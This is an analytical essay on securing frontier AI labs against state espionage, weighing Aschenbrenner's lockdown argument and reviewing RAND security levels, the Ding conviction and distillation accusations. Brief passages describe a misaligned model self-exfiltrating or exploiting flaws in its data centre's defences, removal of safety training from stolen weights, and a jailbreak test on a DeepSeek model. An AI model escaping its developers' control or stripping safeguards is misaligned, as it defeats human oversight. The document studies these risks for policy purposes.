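# The safety case for securing frontier AI labs against state espionage

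## What frontier AI labs have to protect, and from whom

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some writers who worry about an AI catastrophe argue that these companies need the security of a weapons programme: isolated data centres, vetted staff, secrecy about research, and close work with intelligence agencies. Without it, they say, a rival state will steal the models or the methods behind them, and the leading labs will lose the time they might have spent making AI safe. Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, but if this argument is right, the public has an interest in their security too.

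### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called *model weights*. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and the resulting weights encode the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

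Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and the copy is identical, so whoever holds it has the same model. The lab still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs. One is the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. That figure is not the full cost, because the thief also has to own or rent specialised chips and have people who know how to run them. A state that wants thousands of copies working at once needs many of both, but it still avoids the research, the data collection and the training run.

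The thief also escapes the owner's restrictions. A lab can monitor its customers and cut them off, but it can't do either with a stolen copy. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the model's weights, which the thief can alter. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reported that his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released freely, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was a modest model even then, so that price is weak evidence of what the same job would cost on a frontier model, but a thief who has the weights could attempt it without further access to the lab.

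Some properties of model weights make them easier to protect. The file for a frontier model is terabytes in size, and a terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, so a lab that monitors its network has a chance to notice a theft. Customers use the model through an online interface and never need the file, so in principle a lab can keep it in a few places and monitor those. In practice labs have been less strict, and Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk, that some weights were still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

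### Algorithmic insights

*Algorithmic insights* are the methods and know-how for building better models. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes in this category designs for a model's internal structure, training recipes, and techniques that make a finished model run faster or reason better. It excludes chips, data, model weights and general knowledge that is already public.

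Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a useful example because one engineer can explain it to another in a short conversation. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers published the core of this method in 2017, so nobody had to steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what a rival would have gained by getting it earlier. The rival would still have had to train its own language models, but it could have made all of them more useful, and the advantage would have carried over to each later generation.

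The value of such methods can be roughly estimated. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to the same study, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That is nearly a threefold gain per year, so a developer one year behind on methods, but equal in everything else, would need about three times the computing power to get the same result.

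Insights are harder to guard than weights, mainly because they don't exist in just one form. A training recipe exists in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, and it can leak from any of these. Many employees also need it to do their jobs. Insights are harder still to guard when they are small, and Thiergart points out that a secret of this sort can be a couple of lines of code. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models use to relate each word to the others around it, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Outsiders can also work out some insights by watching how a product behaves.

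The thief's own resources matter more with a stolen training recipe than with stolen weights. A recipe is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, though the thief could sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Insights can also lose their value if a rival finds them independently, which may happen within weeks, or if better ones replace them, but some might stay valuable for years.

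### Theft, leakage, distillation and sabotage

Most people picture espionage as theft, where an outsider breaks into a network or an employee recruited by a foreign service carries material out.

Staff can leak secrets without anyone stealing them, by saying too much at a conference or taking what they know to a competitor. Technical controls do little to prevent such leaks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources as the top threat, and careless conversation was among their main worries.

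*Distillation* is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many questions to the stronger model (the "teacher"), collects the answers, and trains a weaker model (the "student") to give similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. A competitor can do it to another lab's model through ordinary customer access, so securing the weights does not prevent it. The resulting model has different weights but some of the teacher's abilities. RAND nevertheless lists distillation among the ways to take a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit distillation from reasoning models as one of the techniques that helped the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with leading American models using much less computing power. They do not say in that passage whose models were the teachers.

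In sabotage, an attacker corrupts a lab's data, models or machines instead of copying them. Thiergart expects this danger to persist even if rivals catch up.

### A scale of attackers

Whether a lab is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND sorts attacks into five levels of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Level | What the operation amounts to | Example |
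| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A well-known criminal hacking group |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
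| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access that a state has built up over decades | One of the handful of operations that a leading state puts first |

The scale grades operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for very few targets. So the level a lab faces from China's intelligence services, for example, depends on how badly China wants what the lab has. Ladish thinks it is realistic to expect the top states to treat the top AI companies as high-priority targets, and much of the case for a lockdown rests on that expectation.

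Two scales of defence correspond to the scale of attack. The *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, describe protection for weights, and the *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, describe protection for algorithmic insights. Each level is meant to counter attackers at the same-numbered level, so SL3 should stop most of what a criminal group can do. The insight levels add measures to the corresponding weight levels, and a lab may reasonably choose a higher level for one asset than for the other. RAND words the higher levels more cautiously, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

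These scales rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people for the first study and drew on 20 for the second. The experts in the first agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5, the levels the safety argument depends on. RAND thinks it is more likely to have underestimated states than overestimated them, because several interviewees with national security experience said the public never hears of most top-level operations, a claim outsiders have no good way to check.

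### How safety writers came to care about espionage

The safety argument comes from people who work in, or write for, the field that studies catastrophic risk from AI. Several of the most prominent have also worked at frontier labs.

An early form of the worry was about publishing. In 2017, when the leading AI companies presented much of their research at open conferences, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether this was good for the world in the long run. He thought that openness did mostly good in the short term and made it less likely that a small group would monopolise advanced AI. But if every developer has the same algorithms, the race to build superintelligent AI becomes closer, and a close race "removes the option of pausing". If a control mechanism takes six months of extra work once the rest of the system functions, a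 developer with a rival right behind it may have to skip that work or give up the lead. Bostrom was writing about voluntary publication, but theft tightens a race in much the same way, though it helps the thief rather than every competitor.

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), two staff members of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested computer security as a career for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCR) in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. Ladish and Heim (2022) followed that post with a fuller argument about states in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. At the time, Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and Heim worked at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. They expected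 governments to become interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to hack the organisations building it. They argued that better security would relieve the competitive pressure on careful developers and make it harder for careless ones to catch up. They made clear that their forecast depended on states coming to see AGI as strategically important, since otherwise states would have less reason to pursue it, whatever its real importance.

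Few people worked on the subject at that point. Ladish later recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, had been Anthropic's entire security team. By February 2024 he estimated that the team had a few dozen people. In the meantime, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had started steering its readers towards the field with *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

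On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, which Kannegieter (2024) calls a "book-sized manuscript" in *AI Timelines and National Security*. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that the labs measured their security against "random tech startups" when they should compare themselves with national defence projects. He named China's Ministry of State Security as the adversary to prepare for. He also argued that security was needed sooner, because although the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much, the labs were already working out the "algorithmic secrets" that would lead to AGI.

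This shift from careers and careful developers to military competition between states drew a criticism that applied less to the earlier posts. Scholars of international relations use *securitization* to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the term to his essay and argues that the essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

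## The safety argument, premise by premise

The argument for a lockdown is best known from *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. A *lockdown* is the full package of weapons-programme security measures, meant to defeat espionage that a leading state treats as a priority. Aschenbrenner wrote a polemic, so he presents the steps of his argument in no strict order and leaves some of them unstated. The steps form seven premises when put in order.

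| | Premise | Later section that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | States will try hard to steal frontier AI. | What spies and rivals have taken so far |
| 2 | At present they would succeed. | What spies and rivals have taken so far |
| 3 | Theft removes the leader's lead time, and with it the time to make AI safe. | Whether secrecy protects a lead, and whether a lead buys safety |
| 4 | Theft also puts models without safeguards in more hands. | What spies and rivals have taken so far |
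| 5 | Only state-grade measures stop a state. | Defences for model weights; separating and vetting researchers |
| 6 | These measures need years of preparation and government help. | Defences for model weights; what intelligence agencies bring to the labs |
| 7 | They cost less than they save. | Costs to safety research and oversight; securitization; cooperation with rivals; deterrence and verification |

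If all seven premises hold, labs and governments should start work on a lockdown now, before they are certain they will need one. A security professional could judge the premises about spying and defence (1, 2, 5 and 6) without any opinion about AI risk. Only the premises about lost time and unguarded models (3 and 4) involve danger to the world at large. The premise about the lockdown's downsides (7) depends on how much one cares about other things.

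### Aschenbrenner's version and its figures

The claim that states will try hard is largely a forecast. Aschenbrenner lists what hackers and intelligence agencies have already managed, such as taking 22 million security-clearance files from the American government, and predicts that AI will become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". In 2024 he did not think China had reached that point. He called this the saving grace, because American labs only had to keep their security ahead of a Chinese effort that was still growing. A thin record of major thefts would not refute his forecast, since he expects most of the effort to come later.

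He offers less evidence for the claim that a company can't stop such an effort alone. He cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still take the weights after a lab had done everything a private company can do, and that getting the chance of theft below ten percent would more or less require a government project. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and 17 agreed that no company would reach SL5, RAND's top level of protection, without legal pressure and government help. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most security professionals do, so the poll is better evidence of opinion in the field than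 of the actual odds.

Aschenbrenner starts his estimate of the lead by converting algorithmic insights into computing power. He assumes gains of half an order of magnitude a year, about the threefold rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give. At that rate, two years of unshared methods equal ten times the computing power and four years equal a hundred times, which is one way to arrive at his estimate that the secrets "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". He expects new training methods to add to this. He guesses that export controls on Nvidia chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, and concludes that the secrets matter much more than the chips.

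These figures describe the lead of several years that he thinks American labs could build if they stopped leaking, not what a thief would have gained when he wrote. Dean's scenario puts China about six months behind until early 2027, and on the same trend, six months of progress in methods amounts to less than a factor of two.

The next premise is that a lead gives the leading project time for safety. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months, though he does not derive either figure. With the longer lead, he thinks, the project could take an extra six months for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. It could also, in his view, direct its systems towards defence against a newly invented weapon of mass destruction, or give officials time to decide. With the shorter lead, he sees "no room at all to get safety right".

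He most fears a theft just before an *intelligence explosion*, when AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. If China stole a model that could do this research, it could start its own intelligence explosion even from far behind. He expects that China might then skip safety precautions to go faster, and that the United States would feel forced to run similar risks. He argues at length that theft would close the gap, but he mostly takes it for granted that a country with a wide lead would use it to work on safety. It could also use the lead to build products or get further ahead.

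He considered the matter urgent because he thought in 2024 that AGI might be three or four years away, and that protecting weights from a state would take years of work on hardware and data centres. A lab that reached AGI first without this protection would have to either press on while China took the results or wait for the protection to be built and risk its lead. Some security measures also require government powers, such as the power to vet employees intensively or imprison people who leak.

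Estimates of the time needed vary. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites an expert who thought SL4 alone would take one and a half to two years or more, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. Dean allows about twelve months to get from SL3 to SL5 if the government makes it a top priority. At the Berkeley workshop, 15 of the 27 participants doubted that it could be done in under six months, even with a budget of over $100 billion. The newest evidence is somewhat more hopeful. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technologies are already enough to build an SL5 facility for running trained models. That means less has to be invented than Aschenbrenner thought, but the design does not cover training new models, and the facility still has to be built.

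### Ninety percent against nothing

The obvious objection is that a lockdown would slow the labs down. Aschenbrenner answers that the labs are stuck in a tragedy of the commons. A lab that adopts a security measure that slows it by 10 percent may fall behind its competitors, but the country gains if every lab adopts it. He would rather America keep 90 percent of its speed as a national edge than have no edge at all, "with everything instantly stolen".

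This comparison is easy to win because it puts both ends at the extreme. Suppose a lab keeps a share *s* of its old speed under lockdown. Suppose also that a share *a* of its new insights leaks without the lockdown and a smaller share *b* leaks with it. The country then keeps 1 − *a* to itself without the lockdown and *s*(1 − *b*) with it, so the lockdown pays when

*s* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

Aschenbrenner sets *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, which makes the right-hand side zero, so any slowdown short of a complete stop is worth it. The answer is less clear with milder numbers, chosen here only for illustration. If 40 percent leaks without the lockdown and 10 percent with it, the lab has to keep at least two thirds of its speed. If 20 percent leaks without it and 10 percent with it, the lab has to keep at least 89 percent, and Aschenbrenner's figure of 90 percent barely meets that threshold.

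Some leakage might continue even under lockdown. Dean cites a second poll, from January 2025, in which ten respondents gave a 51 percent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project had selected them to avoid this. One spy wouldn't carry out everything, and ten respondents are very few. Still, a lockdown that fails in this way half the time would protect less than one that works.

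Aschenbrenner also argues that labs would lose more research time by waiting. He thinks the American government will eventually see what is at stake and demand a crackdown, which would set back a lab starting from nothing far more than one that had tightened its security step by step. A lab that doubts the government will ever do this has less reason to start early.

### Three safety arguments and a national one

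The argument so far has mostly been that theft would let a rival catch up, and that a close race would leave no time for safety. If this *lead argument* is right, labs need to protect both weights and algorithmic insights from the strongest states, because those are the states that could use them to catch up. Aschenbrenner doesn't distinguish this argument from two other safety arguments, which support different measures.

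The *proliferation argument* is about everyone else who might get hold of a powerful model, and it applies even if the leader stays well ahead. Aschenbrenner compares the problem to nuclear weapons, which the United States tries to keep from rogue states even though their arsenals would be much smaller than its own. A terrorist group or a government such as North Korea's could steal a model, get around its safeguards and use it to develop weapons. The thief doesn't need to be competing to build frontier models. Harris and Harris give the example of Russia, which lacks the chips and talent to train one but may have enough computing power to run a stolen one.

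Harris and Harris conclude that stopping criminal groups takes many of the measures from SL4 and SL5, because intelligence officials told them that states often train or back such groups. That is more security than one might expect, since most of these thieves are weaker than China's intelligence services and SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups.

A bigger difficulty is that powerful models spread without theft. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with *open weights*, which anyone can download. A terrorist who can download a strong model gains from stealing a frontier model only the capabilities that the free one lacks. The safeguards on the free models may also be weak. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a test by the American government's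 Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The proliferation argument is therefore strongest when frontier models are far ahead of open models. It would also get stronger if Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, which Anthropic thinks is starting to happen.

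The *containment argument* is that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might try to escape their control, and that a secure data centre would make this harder. The argument applies even if nobody tries to steal from the lab. Aschenbrenner gives it little more than a sentence, asking how stupid people would feel if they lost control of a superintelligence because they hadn't tested it in an isolated cluster first.

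Dean considers models that take over part of their own data centre and run work that nobody monitors, and models that copy themselves to storage outside it (*self-exfiltration*). The hacking ability that the scenario gives China's best model in December 2027 would imply a 50 percent chance of successful self-exfiltration, but Dean lowers this to 10 percent because he assumes that SL5-grade protection is in place by then. The numbers are guesses within a scenario and rest partly on the poll of ten people, but he has a good reason not to go to zero. A model that works inside the defences may notice flaws in them, and AI systems may be writing most of the security code by that stage.

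Close monitoring and limits on outgoing data work against both a thief and the model itself. Security clearances and secrecy about research do little against a model that is already inside, so the containment argument supports only part of a lockdown. But that argument would still apply if the lab had no foreign rival.

All three arguments are separate from the national argument, which is that the free world must get to superintelligence before China does. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence will decide military competition and that "the preservation of the free world" is at stake. A reader might reject the national argument because they think no single country should hold such power, or because they see the race itself as the greater danger.

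Most of the premises survive that rejection, including those about what spies want, what they can take, what would stop them, how long the defences take to build, and how dangerous models are without safeguards. But the rejection weakens the premise about lost time, because it is no longer obvious why the present leader should keep its lead. One would have to show that the leader is more careful than the thief, or else rely on Bostrom's point that close races are dangerous whoever is in them. That point would give a leading Chinese lab just as good a reason to guard its methods from American spies.

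The premise about costs is weakened most, because Aschenbrenner's comparison of ninety percent against nothing is about the national edge. A reader who doesn't care about that edge may count a 10 percent slowdown as a benefit, since it delays dangerous systems. That reader would also count any harm to cooperation with China as a serious drawback, which the comparison leaves out.

The national argument and the lead argument conflict at some point, even for someone who accepts both. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the time for safety work. A project that is a year ahead and stops for six months of alignment research gives up half of its lead, and people whose first aim is to beat China have reason to object. Harris and Harris run into this problem when they call for a national project to assess how well it can control its systems before it decides what to build, but also want that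 weighed against "an imperative for speed".

### Where other proponents disagree

Other supporters of stronger security accept only parts of this argument, and some dispute Aschenbrenner's premise that America has a lead to protect. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and concluded that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Until the labs are secured, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose". Much of their evidence comes from unnamed sources, and they blacked out parts of the published text, so outsiders can't check how strong it is. They also say that Chinese labs are genuine contenders even without espionage. If so, a lockdown would protect a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner hopes, because China could close much of the gap without stealing anything.

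Their plan goes well beyond defence. They are designing security for a possible government-backed superintelligence project, and they want it tied to operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, which they see as a way to buy time. None of the seven premises requires these operations, though, and a rival whose projects are attacked has more reason to hurry and to hide its work.

Another dispute is about where a lead comes from. In *2028*, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same range as Aschenbrenner's longer lead, and for partly the same reason. A close race, the company argues, would press labs to release models without proper safety testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. But Anthropic expects the lead to come from tighter export controls on chips and from disrupting distillation. It considers computing power the most important ingredient and says that better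 algorithms multiply computing power but can't replace it. Labs also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to new algorithms. Aschenbrenner called the secrets "a much bigger deal than export controls". If Anthropic is right, stolen insights help a rival short of chips less than he supposed, and keeping research secret delays that rival less. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrain.

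Anthropic also claims that a large lead would make talks with China about AI safety more productive. In Aschenbrenner's chapter, the purpose of the lead is instead to get America through the dangerous period first.

Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND studies on securing AI, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that malicious modification and sabotage also call for state-grade defences. An adversary might plant a hidden flaw in a model now and exploit it in a war years later. Nevo says companies underinvest in security partly because their profits would not suffer in the meantime, and partly because a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind labs that don't. Harris and Harris report a special forces operator's view that someone could knock out a key component of a data centre for under $20,000. The facility's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Such sabotage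 could wipe out a lead without the attacker learning anything, and secrecy about algorithms would not prevent it.

Nevo and Aschenbrenner also differ on timing. Aschenbrenner wants the labs to start tightening security at once and adopt extreme measures within a couple of years. Nevo recommends what he calls *optionality*, meaning that the government should develop the tools for SL5 so that it or the labs can deploy them quickly if AI becomes important enough. He thinks America is years away from being able to protect these systems from hostile states, and he wants the government to start with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

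This position is much easier to defend because it works like insurance. Nevo only has to show that China is likely enough to make AI its top target, and that a lead is likely enough to improve safety, to justify preparing. The slowdown also mostly stops being a concern, since having a tool ready doesn't slow anyone's research. Deciding when to use the tools would still depend on the lead argument.

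Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also prefers to go in stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes binding rules for frontier developers that include strong security standards for model weights, regular attack exercises and work with the government against major threat actors. He also proposes mandatory third-party safety tests, and compares the whole scheme to aircraft regulation. He would consider harsher measures if the most powerful systems come to look more like weaponizable nuclear material, but he doesn't want to impose them before the evidence supports them.

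Amodei accepts much of the national argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry in the next several years, when he expects the critical systems to arrive. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in the same essay he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they have the data centres, the models and daily contact with millions of users. Harris and Harris have a related worry about power and want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. A security programme that hid the labs from outsiders would make it harder to notice if a company or a government abused that power.

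In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take "no normative stance" on which insights a lab should keep secret, although their language sometimes comes close to that of a lockdown. They describe what a lab would have to do if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker, so a lab could agree with everything in the study and still decide to publish its methods. Their answer for the top two levels gives some support to the claims about state-grade measures and government help. They add that some insights could be worth publishing for the good of science, and that it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread.

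## What spies and rivals are known to have taken

A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing a frontier lab's AI secrets for China's benefit. Labs also suspect that spies are approaching their staff more often, and American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying models on a huge scale through products the labs sell. None of these cases involves stolen model weights, which much of a lockdown would be meant to protect. Nobody has shown publicly that a state has taken a frontier lab's weights, though one may have.

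### Two thousand pages from Google

On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The jury took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

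Google had hired Ding in 2019. According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a Justice Department press release from the day after the verdict, he stole more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023, copying them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with a young company in China. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company there and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

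Before the verdict, The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, described how Ding had avoided notice. He never told Google about either company, and during his long trips to China another employee scanned his access badge so that he seemed to be at work. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after the copying began. Ding resigned soon afterwards, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer.

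The documents covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer for training and running AI models. The Justice Department's list of what he took includes no model weights or training recipes. Much of the material also falls outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which excludes chips. The documents would have been useful mainly to someone trying to get more computing power.

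Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so, but the government doesn't have to have ordered the theft. Prosecutors showed that Ding had applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government scheme for attracting skilled people, and had promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop a supercomputer and custom chips. This evidence fits a founder seeking state support at least as well as it fits an agent recruited by an intelligence service.

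So the case is only modest evidence that China makes frontier labs a priority target, but it is better evidence that a state could succeed if it tried. On RAND's scale, Ding was roughly an OC3 attacker, an insider with few resources but real access, and he got two thousand pages out of one of the world's richest technology companies. An intelligence service that recruited someone in his position could presumably do the same. It is less clear that it could also get the weights out, because moving such a large file is much easier to notice.

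An alarm on uploads to personal accounts, or a routine comparison of badge records with computer logins, might have stopped him. Neither requires the level of security used in a weapons programme. Vetting him at hiring would not have helped, because he was hired about three years before the theft.

### Approaches to staff

A New York Times investigation of espionage against technology companies drew on court documents and more than 20 interviews with former law enforcement officials, technology workers and security experts. *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, Key4biz's Italian summary of the investigation, describes how a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his in California and shared his love of climbing. He turned down dinner, then met her again near his hotel the next day and reported it.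 Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy.

A member of that team said that suspected attempts of this kind had almost doubled in the past year and that many of them targeted the AI division. The newspaper found that the spying came from Russia, the Gulf states and competing companies as well as China.

OpenAI has started training its staff to expect such approaches. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes one training scenario, in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. OpenAI employees are also told to avoid clothes with the company logo and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*.

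The training makes Google's figure harder to interpret. People who have learned to look for spies will report more suspicious strangers, including some who are only friendly, so reports could double even if espionage didn't. In fiscal year 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology from American organisations that the government has cleared for secret work, only about 7 percent more than the year before. That count covers technology in general and doesn't measure spying on AI labs.

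DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

One case of alleged spying inside a lab has reached the courts. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Key4biz, citing the New York Times, reports that investigators say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and notes that the only charge is under a federal recording law. Prosecutors have not charged him with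 stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and have said they have no evidence that he worked for a foreign government.

If a court convicts him, the case would show how much one employee can collect without breaking into a computer, but not that a state had spied on OpenAI. People explain their methods to each other in meetings, and cutting a data centre off from the internet doesn't stop someone from recording those conversations. Searching rooms for devices and limiting who attends each discussion would help.

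Some of the suspected thieves are other American companies. Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and a similar claim by Elon Musk's xAI. Companies can take these disputes to court, but a lawsuit is of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

### Copying through the front door

The largest known transfer was by distillation, which needs no spies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Fox News reported that Anthropic had counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could reach, so a single account might not stand out. OpenAI made similar accusations, and in April the White House adopted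 them in a policy memorandum, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed accusation came on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The allegations below follow SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

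| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, from late 2024 | Training R1 and V3 in reasoning, writing, legal work and other tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, from mid-2025 | Training Kimi K2 and K3, especially in software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Improving Qwen at customer service and multi-step tasks |
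| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2, including its reasoning |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, from late 2025 to early 2026 | Improving Step 4 at coding and multi-step tasks |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly accessed these models through false accounts, shared subscriptions and resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies also say MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests an organized, ongoing operation.

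The agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reports that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction and offers awareness as an inference. Knowing about a profitable practice and allowing it is very different from running a priority intelligence operation, so the advisory is better evidence of what Chinese companies want than of what Chinese spies want. There is also some evidence of military interest. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that some researchers working on this kind of distillation had ties to the People's Liberation Army or the defence industry.

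China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said that companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. The Next Web got no comment from any of the six companies.

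The complaint about evidence has some merit. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the advisory, and the labs that hold such records compete with the accused companies. The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's stated training cost also needs care. They call the figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Several models on the list, such as GPT-5, came out well after that and could only have helped with later versions. Distillation from late 2024 onwards may explain much about DeepSeek's newer models but little about the one that made it famous.

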